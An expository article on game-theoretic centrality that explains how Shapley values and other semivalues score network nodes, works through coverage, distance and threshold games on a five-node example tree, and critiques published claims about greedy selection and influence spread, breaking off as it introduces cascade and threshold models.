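# Game-theoretic centrality: measuring the importance of network nodes with cooperative game theory

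## Networks, cooperative games and the Shapley value

Game-theoretic centrality is a family of methods for scoring the importance of each node in a network. The methods come from cooperative game theory, which studies what groups of players can achieve together and how the members might divide the proceeds. The nodes are the players, and every set of nodes has a value. A division rule turns those values into one score per node, which reflects what the node adds to groups of other nodes as well as its position alone. Researchers have applied these methods to subjects such as the spread of information, covert organisations, genes and brain regions.

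### The classical centralities

A network, or graph, is a set of nodes and a set of links, each joining two nodes. The nodes may stand for people, airports, proteins or web pages. In the simplest case, used here, links have no direction and all count the same. Two linked nodes are neighbours. A path leads from one node to another along links without visiting any node twice, and the distance between two nodes is the number of links on the shortest path.

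A centrality is a rule that gives each node of a network a number for its importance. Shvydun (2025), in *Zoo of Centralities*, describes over 400 such rules and reports that more than 40 new ones appear each year, with no agreed definition of what they all try to measure. The idea goes back to work by Bavelas and Leavitt on communication networks in the 1950s. In the 1970s, Freeman put three versions into the form that most people still use, and Bonacich added a fourth.

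Freeman's three centrality measures are degree, closeness and betweenness. Degree centrality is the number of neighbours a node has. Closeness centrality is based on the sum of a node's distances to all other nodes. Some authors report the sum itself, so a lower figure means a more central node, and others report its reciprocal. Betweenness centrality is the sum, over all pairs of other nodes, of the fraction of shortest paths between them that pass through the node. Bonacich's measure, eigenvector centrality, makes a node's score proportional to the sum of its neighbours' scores, so a link to a high-scoring node adds more than a link to a low-scoring one.

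A tree of five nodes is enough to illustrate all four. Its links are A–B, B–C, C–D and C–E, so C is in the middle, D and E are linked directly to it, and A is connected to it through B.

| Node | Degree | Summed distance | Betweenness | Eigenvector (C set to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 9 | 0 | 0.41 |
| B | 2 | 6 | 3 | 0.77 |
| C | 3 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 8 | 0 | 0.54 |
| E | 1 | 8 | 0 | 0.54 |

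The betweenness column counts each pair of nodes once. Some authors count each pair in both directions, which doubles every score but doesn't change the ranking. B scores 3 because the paths from A to C, D and E all run through it. All four measures rank C first and B second. Degree and betweenness give A and D the same score, but closeness and eigenvector centrality rank D higher because it is directly connected to C.

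On larger networks, the measures often also differ on which node ranks first. *Game-theoretic Network Centrality*, a review of the field by Tarkowski, Michalak and colleagues (2018), gives a small sample network in which two nodes tie for the highest degree, one of them has the highest betweenness, and a third node has the best closeness. This is not necessarily a defect. In an epidemic, degree identifies the people who would expose the most others at once, and betweenness identifies the people through whom the disease would have to pass.

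### When several nodes act together

All four measures judge a node by the part it plays alone. Suppose the nodes are the districts of a city that wants to build two hospitals everyone can reach quickly. Choosing the two districts with the highest closeness works poorly on the sample network of Tarkowski and colleagues, because those districts are neighbours and the second hospital would mostly serve people who already have one nearby. Four other pairs of districts do best, and none of them includes the district with the highest closeness.

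Kępczyński and Skibski (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Extending Centrality Measures to Groups*, give an even simpler example. Nine buildings stand in a row along a street, and a company wants to open three stores. The three most central buildings are numbers 4, 5 and 6. With stores there, the distances from each building to its nearest store add up to 12. With stores in buildings 2, 5 and 8, they add up to only 6, because no building is more than one step from a store. The second choice is therefore better if the stores all sell the same things. If the stores are of different types and residents want to visit all three, the total distance to all of the stores matters instead, and buildings 4, 5 and 6 are the best choice. Which group is best therefore depends on the group's purpose as well as on the network.

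A pair of nodes in the example tree can be scored by adding up the distances from the three remaining nodes to the nearer member of the pair. B and C, the two nodes with the best closeness, get a total of 3, which is the lowest possible because each remaining node is at least one step away. A and C also get 3. So here too, the node with the worst closeness, A, is as good a partner for C as B is.

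Everett and Borgatti (1999), in *The centrality of groups and classes*, dealt with the problem by scoring sets of nodes directly. A group centrality assigns a number to each set of nodes, and the classical measures extend to sets fairly naturally. The group degree of a set is the number of nodes outside it that have a neighbour inside it. Group closeness uses the distance from each outside node to the set, usually to its nearest member. Group betweenness uses the shortest paths between outside nodes that pass through at least one member. In the tree, B and C have degrees 2 and 3, but the group degree of {B, C} is 3 rather than 5 because the link between them, which counts towards both degrees, doesn't lead to a node outside the set.

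This answers the question about the hospitals, at least in principle. But people often need a score for each node, because they want to rank authors or decide which single station to protect first, and a list of scores for sets does not provide that. The list also grows very quickly, from 31 non-empty sets of nodes for the tree to over a quadrillion for a network of 50 nodes. Everett and Borgatti proposed a way to measure how far a group's centrality is due to a small subset of its members, which is close to measuring individual credit but does not settle how to do it. Tarkowski and colleagues list some ways to rank individual nodes using the group scores. The top rank could go to the nodes in the best group, to those in the group with the best average per member, or to those that contribute most to the groups they join. Cooperative game theory develops the last idea.

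### Dividing the worth of a group

A cooperative game consists of a set N of n players and a value function v, often called the characteristic function. The value function assigns a worth v(S) to every set of players S, called a coalition. The worth is what the coalition could achieve, and the empty set is worth 0. The definition includes no moves or strategies.

Szczepański (2015), in *Fast Algorithms for Game-Theoretic Centrality Measures*, gives an example with three apple pickers, X, Y and Z, who own stands of height 20, 40 and 20. A coalition picks ten apples for each unit of height it can reach. That height is usually the height of its tallest stand, but all three pickers together can reach 60 by placing the two low stands side by side and putting the tall one on top. X alone, Z alone, and X and Z together are therefore each worth 200 apples. Y is worth 400, either alone or with one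 other picker, and all three together are worth 600.

How much X adds to a coalition depends on who is already in it. The marginal contribution of a player i to a coalition S is the change in worth when i joins, v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). X adds 200 to the empty set, nothing to Y or Z alone, and 200 to Y and Z together. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed averaging a player's marginal contributions over all the orders in which the players might arrive. With three players there are six orders. X contributes 200 in the two orders where it comes first, 0 in the two where it comes second, and 200 in the two where it comes last, which averages to 133⅓. Z gets the same, Y gets 333⅓, and the three shares add up to the 600 apples.

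In general, write Pre(i) for the set of players who arrive before i in a given order. The Shapley value of player i is

φᵢ(v) = (1 / n!) · Σ ( v(Pre(i) ∪ {i}) − v(Pre(i)) ), summed over all n! orders.

A second formula runs over coalitions and is usually easier to work with:

φᵢ(v) = Σ ( |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ) · ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ), summed over all coalitions S that do not contain i.

The two formulas agree because the weight in the second is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. The members of S can line up ahead of i in |S|! ways, and the remaining players can line up behind i in (n − |S| − 1)! ways. The Shapley value is also the amount player i can expect to add to a random coalition of the other players, if the coalition's size is first drawn uniformly from 0 to n − 1 and its members are then drawn at random.

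Shapley justified this way of averaging by stating four conditions that a fair division ought to meet and proving that it is the only rule that meets them all. Efficiency requires the scores to add up to v(N), the worth of the set of all players. Symmetry requires two players to get the same score if they make the same marginal contribution to every coalition that contains neither of them. The null-player condition gives a score of 0 to any player whose marginal contribution is always 0. Additivity applies when one game gives each coalition the sum of its worths in two other games with the same players. Each player's score in that game must then be the sum of that player's scores in the other two.

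In the apple game, symmetry gives X and Z equal shares, and efficiency makes the shares add up to 600. Many divisions meet both conditions, so the other two conditions are needed to determine a single one.

Additivity is the least obviously fair of the conditions. In 1985 Young showed that it and the null-player condition can be replaced with one requirement, strong monotonicity. If a player's marginal contribution to every coalition is at least as high in one game as in another, the player's score must be at least as high too. Tarkowski and colleagues point out that this requirement has a natural meaning for two networks on the same nodes. If a node adds at least as much to every coalition in the first network as in the second, its score in the first should not be lower.

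### Other ways to weight coalitions

Efficiency makes obvious sense when there are apples or money to hand out. Someone who only wants to gauge a player's power can do without it, as Szczepański remarks, and it is open to doubt whether efficiency suits a centrality at all. Without it there is a whole class of rules to choose from. Dubey and colleagues introduced them in 1981 under the name of semivalues. A semivalue is an average of marginal contributions in which different coalition sizes may have different weights:

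φᵢ(v) = Σ β(k) · (the average marginal contribution of i to coalitions of size k), summed over k from 0 to n − 1.

The weights β(k) are non-negative and add up to 1, and coalitions of the same size count equally. Every semivalue satisfies the symmetry, null-player and additivity conditions. Only the Shapley value, with β(k) = 1/n for each size, is also efficient.

The best-known alternative to the Shapley value is the Banzhaf index, which Banzhaf proposed in 1965 to measure power in voting. It gives equal weight to every coalition, whereas the Shapley value gives equal weight to every coalition size. Medium-sized coalitions therefore count most in the Banzhaf index, because there are far more of them than very small or very large ones. With five players, the Shapley value puts a weight of 1/5 on each size from 0 to 4, while the Banzhaf index puts weights of 1/16, 4/16, 6/16, 4/16 and 1/16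 on them. In the apple game, the Banzhaf index gives 100 to X, 300 to Y and 100 to Z. The ranking is the same as before, but the values add up to only 500, which leaves 100 apples unallocated.

At one extreme, all the weight is on coalitions of size 0, and a player's score is v({i}), the value the player achieves alone. If the value function is group degree, group closeness or group betweenness, this score is the node's ordinary degree, closeness or betweenness. The classical measures are therefore special cases in which cooperation does not affect the score. At the other extreme, all the weight is on coalitions of size n − 1, and the score is v(N) − v(N without i), the amount that everyone together would lose if player i left.

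Weights between the two extremes can reflect a fact about the problem. Tarkowski and colleagues describe a delivery network in which parcels always travel by the shortest route and an adversary has planted moles at some of the nodes to intercept them. Nodes a and b each lie on 44 shortest paths, more than any other node. But their paths overlap heavily, so together they cover only 56, whereas either one paired with a third node, c, covers 80.

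Now suppose that two nodes, chosen at random, have moles, and that a security team can clear one of them. A path becomes safe only if the other mole is not also on it, so a node's importance is its average marginal contribution to coalitions of exactly one other node, which means β(1) = 1. Clearing c makes 24¾ paths safe on average, while clearing a or b makes only 16¾ safe. The team should therefore clear c first, although a and b each lie on more paths.

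### From a value function to a centrality

A game-theoretic centrality combines a value function, usually a group centrality that fits the purpose, with a rule of division, usually the Shapley value or another semivalue. Tarkowski and colleagues define it as such a pair. Some measures don't separate the two parts so clearly. One family builds the network into the rule of division by letting only connected nodes cooperate, and the Myerson value is its best-known member. The oldest game-theoretic centrality, by Grofman and Owen in 1982, used the Banzhaf index.

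Zigliotto (2025), in *Past-aware game-theoretic centrality*, gives a practical interpretation of the recipe. A city plans to build several schools or hospitals, and the planner has to place the first one without knowing how many will follow or where. Let v(S) measure how well a set S of sites serves the city, for instance by adding up 1 divided by the distance to the nearest site in S over all the other locations. A sensible choice is the site with the highest Shapley value, because it is expected to add the most to a random set of future sites. The earlier problem with two hospitals was different because the planner controlled both sites and should have looked for the best pair. A score for single nodes makes most sense when somebody else, or chance, determines which other nodes are chosen.

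By custom, "game-theoretic centrality" refers only to measures that use cooperative game theory. Other work on networks uses strategic game theory, in which each player independently chooses an action, but it does not usually go by this name.

Computing the Shapley value directly from the formula over coalitions requires 2ⁿ⁻¹ marginal contributions for every node, and for many kinds of game no fast exact method is known. The computation is often easier for games on networks than for games in general. Szczepański's thesis shows that for value functions built on degree, closeness and betweenness, counting the cases in which a node makes a difference gives the exact Shapley value in time polynomial in the size of the network.

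The Shapley value of the simplest game on a network takes hardly any computation. Let v(S) be the number of links with both ends inside S. In the example tree, {A, B} is worth 1, {A, C} is worth 0, {B, C, D} is worth 2 and the whole tree is worth 4. A node that joins S adds 1 for each neighbour already in S. If the nodes arrive in the order D, A, C, B, E, then D and A add nothing, C adds 1 for its link to D, B adds 2 for its links to A and C, and E adds 1 for its link to C. In the reverse order, E and B add nothing, C adds 2, and A and D add 1 each. The end of a link that arrives second gets the credit for it, so reversing the order moves the credit to the other end. Each end therefore gets the credit in half of the 120 orders, and the Shapley value of a node is half its degree, which is 0.5 for A, D and E, 1 for B and 1.5 for C. These values add up to 4, as efficiency requires.

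The four conditions give the same result without averaging. The game is the sum of four smaller games, one for each link. In the game for the link A–B, a coalition is worth 1 if it contains both A and B and 0 otherwise. C, D and E are null players in this game, so they get nothing. A and B are interchangeable and the total is 1, so they get ½ each. By additivity, each node's Shapley value is the sum of its values in the four games.

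The result holds for other networks too. Szczepański credits Deng and Papadimitriou with a 1994 version for weighted links, in which each end of a link gets half its weight. Ryzák and Kroupa (2026), in *A Tractable Class of Cooperative Games Defined by Directed Networks*, also allow directed links. A node's score is then half the total weight of the links into and out of it, and the Banzhaf index gives the same score.

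Every semivalue gives the same ranking here, except the one that puts all its weight on the empty set and gives every node 0. As Zigliotto's worked example implies, a random coalition of k other nodes contains any given neighbour with probability k / (n − 1), so a node's expected contribution is its degree multiplied by a number that is the same for all nodes. In the tree, putting all the weight on the set of the four other nodes makes the scores equal to the degrees, 1, 2, 3, 1 and 1, which add up to 8 because each link counts once at each end.

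So for this value function, the Shapley value reduces to a measure that can be read quickly off the network. Ryzák and Kroupa attribute this to the fact that all the worth in the game comes from pairs. Adding a third node to a linked pair never changes the value of their link. In the hospital example, by contrast, the second hospital in the neighbouring district lost most of its value because of the first. To capture that kind of overlap, the value function has to let the worth of a node depend on which others are already in the group.

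## Choosing a few nodes that reach the rest of a network

An advertiser with only a few free samples wants to give them to people who have as many different friends as possible between them. Two popular people with the same friends are a poor choice, just as two hospitals in neighbouring districts were. The coverage game has the simplest value function with this kind of overlap. A coalition's value is the number of nodes in it or adjacent to it. In the example tree, {C} is worth 4, because C has three neighbours, and {B} is worth 3. Together they are worth 5 rather than 7, because B and C are counted in both values. D adds 2 to the empty coalition but nothing to a coalition that contains C.

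Suri and Narahari (2008), in *Determining the Top-k Nodes in Social Networks using the Shapley Value*, applied a game of this kind to scientific collaboration. Each node is a researcher, and a link joins two researchers who have written a paper together. They wanted to find the m researchers who together have the most co-authors.

Suri and Narahari define a group's worth as the number of nodes adjacent to its members, but they don't specify whether the members themselves can count. Tarkowski and colleagues interpret this as group degree, which excludes members. The set of all nodes would then be worth 0, which conflicts with Suri and Narahari's statement that adding a node never lowers a group's worth. The statement holds if a member counts whenever it is adjacent to another member. In *Efficient Computation of the Shapley Value for Game-Theoretic Network Centrality*, Michalak, Aadithya and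 colleagues (2013) count every member, whether or not it is adjacent to another, and the coverage game defined above is theirs.

Finding the best group of m nodes is hard on a large network. Suri and Narahari show that it is at least as hard as choosing m sets from a collection so that together they contain as many elements as possible. That problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for solving every case of it would also give fast methods for many other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. In practice, people settle for a good group that may not be the best.

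Suri and Narahari compute each node's Shapley value and take the m nodes with the highest values. They estimated the values by sampling thousands of random orders and averaging each node's marginal contributions over them. They tested the method on 8,361 physicists who had posted papers on high-energy theory between 1995 and 1999, choosing groups of 5 to 90, and compared it with taking the m researchers with the most co-authors. The groups chosen by Shapley value reached more people. But they tested no other alternative, and choosing by number of co-authors is a weak baseline because it ignores overlap.

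### An exact formula

In *Efficient Computation of the Shapley Value for Centrality in Networks*, Aadithya, Ravindran and colleagues showed that the sampling was unnecessary. They found an exact formula for the coverage game that uses only the degrees of a node and its neighbours.

To derive it, pick any node u and ask who gets the credit for covering it. Call u together with its neighbours the closed neighbourhood of u. As the nodes arrive in random order, u becomes covered at the moment when the first member of this neighbourhood arrives, and later members add nothing as far as u is concerned. If u has degree d, the neighbourhood has 1 + d members, and each of them is equally likely to come first. So each member earns 1/(1 + d) for u on average. A node i belongs to its own closed neighbourhood and to those of its neighbours, and its Shapley value is therefore

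φᵢ = 1/(1 + dᵢ) + Σ 1/(1 + dᵤ), summed over all neighbours u of i,

where dᵢ and dᵤ are the degrees of i and u.

In the example tree, A has one link and its neighbour B has two, so A scores 1/2 + 1/3 = 0.833. B scores 1/3 + 1/2 + 1/4 = 1.083, and C scores 1/4 + 1/3 + 1/2 + 1/2 = 1.583. D and E score 1/2 + 1/4 = 0.75 each. The five scores add up to 5, the number of nodes, as efficiency requires. The average score in any network is therefore 1, and a node that scores above 1 contributes more coverage than average.

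C and B come first and second, as they did under all four classical measures. But A ranks above D and E, even though it is farthest from the other nodes. Without A, only B can cover A, and only B and C can cover B. D is less useful because its one neighbour, C, has two other neighbours that can also cover it.

### How the score differs from degree

A node with many neighbours has many terms in its sum, so degree still matters, but each term is smaller when the neighbour has many links of its own. In a star with one centre linked to three leaves that have no other links, the centre scores 1/4 + 3 × 1/2 = 1.75. In a clique of five nodes, where every node is linked to every other, each node has degree 4 but scores only 5 × 1/5 = 1, because any one member can cover the whole clique and all five share the credit. The Shapley value therefore ranks the centre of the star above a member of the clique,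 even though the centre has a lower degree.

The same happens in any regular network, where all nodes have the same degree d. Each node's score is the sum of 1 + d terms of size 1/(1 + d), which is 1 whatever the value of d. Michalak and colleagues give a less extreme case, a small network in which two nodes have five neighbours each. The first is the only neighbour of two other nodes, while every neighbour of the second has at least one other neighbour. The first therefore has the higher Shapley value, despite their equal degree.

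Michalak and colleagues sum this up with an idea that Bonacich put forward in 1987, that a node gains power from being connected to nodes that have little. They also point out that a new link between a strong node and a weak one raises the strong node's score and lowers the weak one's. Suppose a node with one link gets a second, to a node that already has d links. Under the formula, it gains 1/(2 + d) for helping to cover its new neighbour but loses 1/6, because its share of the credit for covering itself falls from 1/2 to 1/3. The loss is larger than the gain if d is 5 or more. Someone who wants a measure of popularity might well find it odd that a node's score can fall when it gets a new link, since its degree never does. But the score makes sense as a measure of how much a person adds to an audience, because a person whom others can easily reach adds less.

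### Domination in directed networks

A very similar score already existed for directed networks, where each link points from one node to another. It came from the study of domination. A link from a to b might mean that a beat b in a tournament, or that b follows a on a social network. The obvious measure of a's strength is its outdegree, the number of nodes it dominates. Van den Brink and Gilles proposed the β-measure as an alternative. Each dominated node has one unit to give away, and it splits the unit equally among all the nodes that dominate it:

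β(a) = Σ 1/p(b), summed over all nodes b that a dominates,

where p(b) is the number of nodes that dominate b. A player who beats three opponents, each of whom has lost to ten players in all, gets 0.3. A player whose only win is over somebody otherwise unbeaten gets 1. Bouyssou and Marchant (2018), in *The β-ranking and the β-measure for directed networks*, compare the idea to the Elo ratings in chess, where a win over a strong opponent earns more points than a win over a weak one.

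Tarkowski and colleagues trace the β-measure's connection with cooperative games to a 1994 working paper by van den Brink and Borm. If a coalition is worth the number of nodes that at least one of its members dominates, then the β-measure is the Shapley value of the game. As in the coverage game, the credit for b goes to whichever of its p(b) dominators arrives first, and each has the same chance. The only real difference is that a node in the coverage game also covers itself. Replacing every undirected link with two directed ones and letting every node dominate itself turns the β-measure into the coverage score.

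Without that last step, the scores in the example tree are 0.5 for A, 1.33 for B, 2.5 for C and 0.33 each for D and E. These are the Shapley values of Suri and Narahari's game when only nodes adjacent to a member count. The order is unchanged, but the gaps are wider. C gets all the credit for D and E, because neither can now cover itself.

Bouyssou and Marchant give five conditions that together single out the ranking by β-measure. Ranking by outdegree satisfies four of them, including that a node rises when it gains an outgoing link and that isolated nodes make no difference. It fails the fifth, which they call independence of local density. Suppose three nodes are each dominated by their own separate pair, and links are then added until all six dominators dominate all three nodes. Each dominator's outdegree rises from one to three, but it now shares each dominated node with five others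 instead of one, so its β-measure is 3 × 1/6 = 1/2, the same as before. If each node needs only one dominator, a planner who will use all six gains nothing from the extra links, but a planner who can use only one now reaches three nodes instead of one.

Van den Brink, Borm and colleagues (2008) extended the β-measure to undirected networks in *Characterizations of the Beta and the Degree Network Power Measure* and found that it is closely related to degree. If each node repeatedly splits its score among its neighbours in the same way as it split the original unit, the scores approach a limit that is proportional to degree. Scores proportional to degree don't change in further rounds, because every node sends the same amount along each of its links and gets the same amount back.

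### Longer reach and higher thresholds

A message may travel more than one step, and one friend's example may not be enough to persuade someone. Michalak and colleagues worked out the Shapley value for several games that allow for these possibilities.

In the distance game, a coalition's value is the number of nodes within a fixed distance of it. The argument about who arrives first still works if the closed neighbourhood of u consists of u and all nodes within that distance of it. The coverage formula then holds with the degree replaced by the number of other nodes within that distance. Links may also have lengths, and each node may have its own cutoff distance.

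A distance game counts a friend and a friend of a friend equally if both are within the cutoff. In the decay game, a node at distance r from the nearest member of the coalition adds f(r) to the coalition's worth, where f is a decreasing function such as f(r) = 1/(1 + r). When every link has length 1, this game is a weighted sum of distance games. The game with cutoff k has weight f(k) − f(k + 1), except that the game with the longest cutoff, K, has weight f(K). A node at distance r counts in every game with a cutoff of at least r, and the weights of those games add up to f(r). Because the Shapley value is additive, a node's Shapley value in the decay game is the same weighted sum of its Shapley values in the distance games.

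In the k-neighbour game, a coalition is worth the number of nodes that are in it or have at least k neighbours in it. This suits a product that people buy only after several of their friends have. Consider a node u of degree d, with d at least k, and look only at the order in which u and its neighbours arrive. If u is among the first k of these 1 + d nodes, it is not yet covered when it arrives, so it earns the credit for itself, and this happens with probability k/(1 + d). Otherwise the credit goes to the neighbour that arrives k-th. A particular neighbour is k-th with probability 1/(1 + d), and u comes later than that with probability (d − k + 1)/d. If d is less than k, the neighbours can never cover u, and u always gets the credit for itself. So a node's score is

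min(1, k/(1 + d)) for itself, plus max(0, (d − k + 1)/(d(d + 1))) for each neighbour,

where d is the degree of the node in question, first its own and then each neighbour's. With k = 1, this is the coverage formula again.

| Node | Degree | Coverage game | Within two steps | Decay, 1/(1 + r) | At least two neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 1.17 |
| B | 2 | 1.08 | 1.23 | 1.03 | 0.83 |
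| C | 3 | 1.58 | 1.23 | 1.12 | 0.67 |
| D | 1 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.17 |
| E | 1 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.17 |

Each game-theoretic column adds up to 5, but the rankings differ. B and C tie when the limit is two steps, since either can reach the whole tree. When a node needs two neighbours in the coalition to be covered, the order reverses and C comes last. A, D and E have one neighbour each, so other nodes can't cover them and each always adds itself to the covered set. C has three neighbours, and two of them have often covered it before it joins.

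Michalak and colleagues also considered links of different strengths, where a node is influenced once the total strength of its links to the coalition passes a threshold. They found no exact formula for the Shapley value in this game, and they suspect that computing it is at least as hard as in weighted voting games, for which no fast exact method is known. Their approximation treats the total strength of a random set of links as normally distributed. It was off by about 10% on networks of 6 nodes and about 5% on networks of 12.

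The exact formulas are fast to compute. For the coverage and k-neighbour games, the running time grows in proportion to the number of nodes plus the number of links. The distance and decay games first need the shortest paths between all pairs of nodes, which takes on the order of nm + n² log n time for n nodes and m links. On the power grid of the western United States, with 4,940 nodes and 6,594 links, computing the coverage scores exactly took 0.43 milliseconds, while sampling took more than two seconds to bring the largest error down to 5%. With a limit of two or three steps, the exact method took about 13 seconds, nearly all of it spent finding the shortest paths.

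The contrast was greatest for the decay game on a network of 16,705 astrophysicists with 121,251 links between co-authors. Sampling ran for more than 40 hours on this network and still had an error of around 50%. These tests establish how to compute the scores, but not whether the highest-scoring nodes make a good group.

### How many nodes it takes to cover half a network

Dharmawan, Limanta and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sphere of Influence Centrality via Shapley Values*, first on random networks of 50 to 100 nodes in which each pair of nodes had a 5% chance of a link. These networks are small enough for a computer to find the best three nodes by trying every group of three. The three nodes with the highest Shapley values covered 93% as many nodes as the best three on average, and 81% in the worst case. With a limit of two steps, the average was 92% and the worst case 78%. When a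 node needed two neighbours to be covered, the figures were again 93% and 81%.

These ratios are high, but the three nodes with the highest degree did about as well in the coverage game. A random network of this kind has few tight clusters, so the Shapley value has little overlap to correct. Choosing nodes by Shapley value and choosing them by degree gave different results on three real networks: European cities linked by roads, television shows' Facebook pages linked by likes, and machine-learning papers linked by citations (the Cora dataset). Dharmawan and colleagues added nodes in order of their scores until the group covered half the network.

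| Network | Coverage game, by Shapley value | Coverage game, by degree | Within three steps, by Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euroroad | 134 | 233 | 131 |
| Facebook TV shows | 134 | 286 | 2 |
| Cora | 99 | 496 | 26 |

On Cora, ranking by degree takes five times as many nodes. The star and the clique suggest a simple explanation. Papers on the same subject often cite each other and the same other papers, and ranking by degree picks one member of such a cluster after another, although each reaches few nodes that the earlier ones didn't. Dharmawan and colleagues instead attribute the difference to influence that cascades far beyond a node's immediate neighbours, but that cannot be right for the coverage game, which counts only immediate neighbours.

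The last column shows that two Facebook pages are enough to reach half the network in three steps, but Euroroad still needs 131 cities, hardly fewer than the 134 it needed with a limit of one step. Those 134 cities must reach at least as much in three steps as in one, and probably far more, so the cities ranked highest for three steps seem to be an inefficient choice. This is probably because adjacent cities can reach nearly the same places in three steps and therefore have similar scores, so the highest scorers are close together. The same happens in the example tree, where B and C tie for first place with a limit of two steps, but adding the second of them to the group reaches no new nodes.

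Dharmawan and colleagues also found that, at around 600 cities, the group sometimes covered less when they raised the number of steps. Raising the number of steps can't reduce a fixed group's coverage, so the drop must come from the ranking, which they recomputed for each number of steps.

These comparisons, like Suri and Narahari's, leave out greedy selection, the method most people would try first. It starts with the node that covers the most of the network, then repeatedly adds the node that covers the most of what is still uncovered. It is easy to run on networks of this size.

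### The guarantee that belongs to greedy selection

The m nodes with the highest Shapley values do not always cover at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best m nodes would cover. Dharmawan and colleagues state that they always do and credit Suri and Narahari with the proof, but Suri and Narahari did not prove this.

The figure of 63% comes from a theorem that Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher published in 1978. It concerns greedy selection, and it applies to value functions that are monotone and submodular. Monotone means that adding a node never lowers the worth of a coalition. Submodular means that a node's marginal contribution never rises as the coalition grows. If every member of S is also in T, and i is in neither, then

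v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ≥ v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T).

The coverage game satisfies both conditions, because a larger coalition can only have covered more of i's neighbourhood before i arrives.

To prove this, suppose that the best m nodes cover Q nodes and the greedy group so far covers c. Adding all of the best m nodes to the greedy group would bring its total to at least Q, an increase of at least Q − c. By submodularity, the amounts that each of them would add on its own sum to at least Q − c, so at least one would add (Q − c)/m or more. The greedy method picks the node that adds the most, so its next choice adds at least that much. Each step therefore leaves at most a fraction 1 − 1/m of the gap between c and Q. After m steps the gap is at most (1 − 1/m)ᵐ of Q. This fraction is less than 1/e, or about 37%, so the greedy group covers at least about 63% of Q. Feige later showed that no fast method can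 guarantee a better fraction unless P = NP, which would mean that fast methods exist for all those other hard problems.

Suri and Narahari prove that finding the best group is NP-hard, note that their game is monotone and submodular, and cite the theorem about greedy selection. They conjecture that their method picks a nearly best node at each step, which they argue would give a guarantee close to 63%, and they leave a proper study to future work. But their method doesn't have the kind of steps the theorem needs, because it computes all the scores once, before choosing any nodes, and doesn't account for what the chosen nodes already cover.

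Choosing the highest-scoring nodes can give poor coverage, as in a network with three separate parts. In one part, two hubs are each linked to the same 30 leaves. In each of the other two parts, 9 centres are all linked to the same 90 leaves. There are no other links. A leaf next to the hubs has degree 2, so a hub scores 1/31 + 30 × 1/3 = 10.03. A leaf in the other parts has degree 9, so a centre scores 1/91 + 90 × 1/10 = 9.01. The two hubs score highest but together cover only 32 nodes, while one centre from each of the larger parts would cover 182. The hubs therefore reach less than 18% of the best possible coverage, far below 63%.

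Greedy selection chooses correctly here by taking a centre, which covers 91 nodes, and then a centre from the other large part, which covers 91 more. Even ranking by degree does better than the Shapley value, because all 18 centres tie for first place. Two of them cover 182 nodes if they come from different parts and 92 if they come from the same part.

A weaker guarantee would fail too. If each of the larger parts has 99 centres sharing 990 leaves, a centre scores 9.90, still less than a hub. The two top-scoring nodes still cover 32 nodes, while the best possible pair now covers 1,982. With more centres, the ratio of the first number to the second can be made as small as one likes. It also doesn't matter much that the parts are separate. Two extra links between leaves would connect the whole original network, and the hubs would still have the highest scores.

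The Shapley value fails here because it gives equal weight to coalitions of every size from 0 to 229, so a node joins a coalition containing half of the other nodes on average, whereas this problem allows only two nodes in total. The nine centres in one part share the credit for their leaves because any of them might come first in a random order of all 230 nodes, even though at most two of them can be chosen. A semivalue that puts all its weight on coalitions of one node would fit the problem better, and it gives a centre about 87 and a hub about 31. But it could still lead to choosing two centres from the same part, since separate scores can't show which nodes duplicate each other.

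### When one neighbour is not enough

The distance and decay games are submodular for the same reason as the coverage game, so greedy selection keeps its guarantee for them. The k-neighbour game is not submodular, although Dharmawan and colleagues say it is. In the example tree with k = 2, D adds only itself to the empty coalition. If B is already in the coalition, D adds itself and C, which now has two neighbours in the coalition. D's marginal contribution rises from 1 to 2 as the coalition grows, which submodularity rules out.

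Greedy selection can then do very badly. Every node on its own is worth exactly 1, so the first choice is arbitrary. In the network of two hubs with 30 shared leaves, the hubs together cover all 32 nodes, because each leaf has both of them as neighbours. But if greedy selection starts with a leaf, its best next step is another leaf, which also covers both hubs, and it ends with only 4 nodes. Ranking by Shapley value selects the two hubs, since a hub scores 5.06 and a leaf 0.73. This gives some support to Suri and Narahari's remark that their method, unlike the greedy one, does not need a submodular function. Their method still has no guarantee, however. In the example tree, A, D and E tie for first place, so the top two could be D and E, which together cover three nodes, or A and D, which cover only two.

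In the tests on real networks, covering half of the nodes with a threshold of two neighbours required 544 nodes on Euroroad, 902 on Facebook and 995 on Cora, about a third of the papers in that network. Dharmawan and colleagues conclude that most real networks are too sparse for this kind of influence to spread widely. The counts may also be affected by how the nodes were ranked. The printed formula for this game gives a node's term for itself as 1/(1 + d), but it should be min(1, k/(1 + d)). With the printed formula, the scores in the example tree add up to 2.92 instead of 5.

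The slip can change the order of the nodes as well as the totals. If all of their neighbours have two or three links, the correct formula ranks a dead end with one link above a crossroads with four, at 1.17 to 1.07, while the printed formula ranks the crossroads higher, at 0.87 to 0.67. If the program used the printed formula, the three figures describe groups chosen by a score other than the Shapley value. If it used the correct one, the road network's group probably contains many dead ends, which add little beyond themselves.

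## Scoring influence when spread is a matter of chance

In the coverage game and its variants, a coalition either reaches a node or doesn't. Recommendations between friends are less dependable, since a person may ignore one message and pass on the next. In 2003, David Kempe, Jon Kleinberg and Éva Tardos described two models of this kind of spread, which most later work uses. Both start with a set of active nodes, called seeds. Activity spreads along directed links until no more nodes become active, and active nodes stay active.

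### Two models of spread

In the independent cascade model, each link from u to v has a probability. When u becomes active, it gets one chance to activate v if v is still inactive, and it succeeds with that probability. Nodes that become active in one round make their own attempts in the next.

In the linear threshold model, each link has a weight, and the weights of the links into a node add up to at most 1. Each node has a random threshold between 0 and 1, and becomes active once the total weight of the links from its active neighbours reaches that threshold.

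In the example tree, suppose the links into B from A and C both have strength ½. If only A is active, B becomes active with probability ½ in either model. If A and C are both active, the probability is ¾ in the cascade model, because B stays inactive only if two separate attempts fail. In the threshold model, B is certain to become active, because the weights add up to 1 and no threshold is higher than 1.

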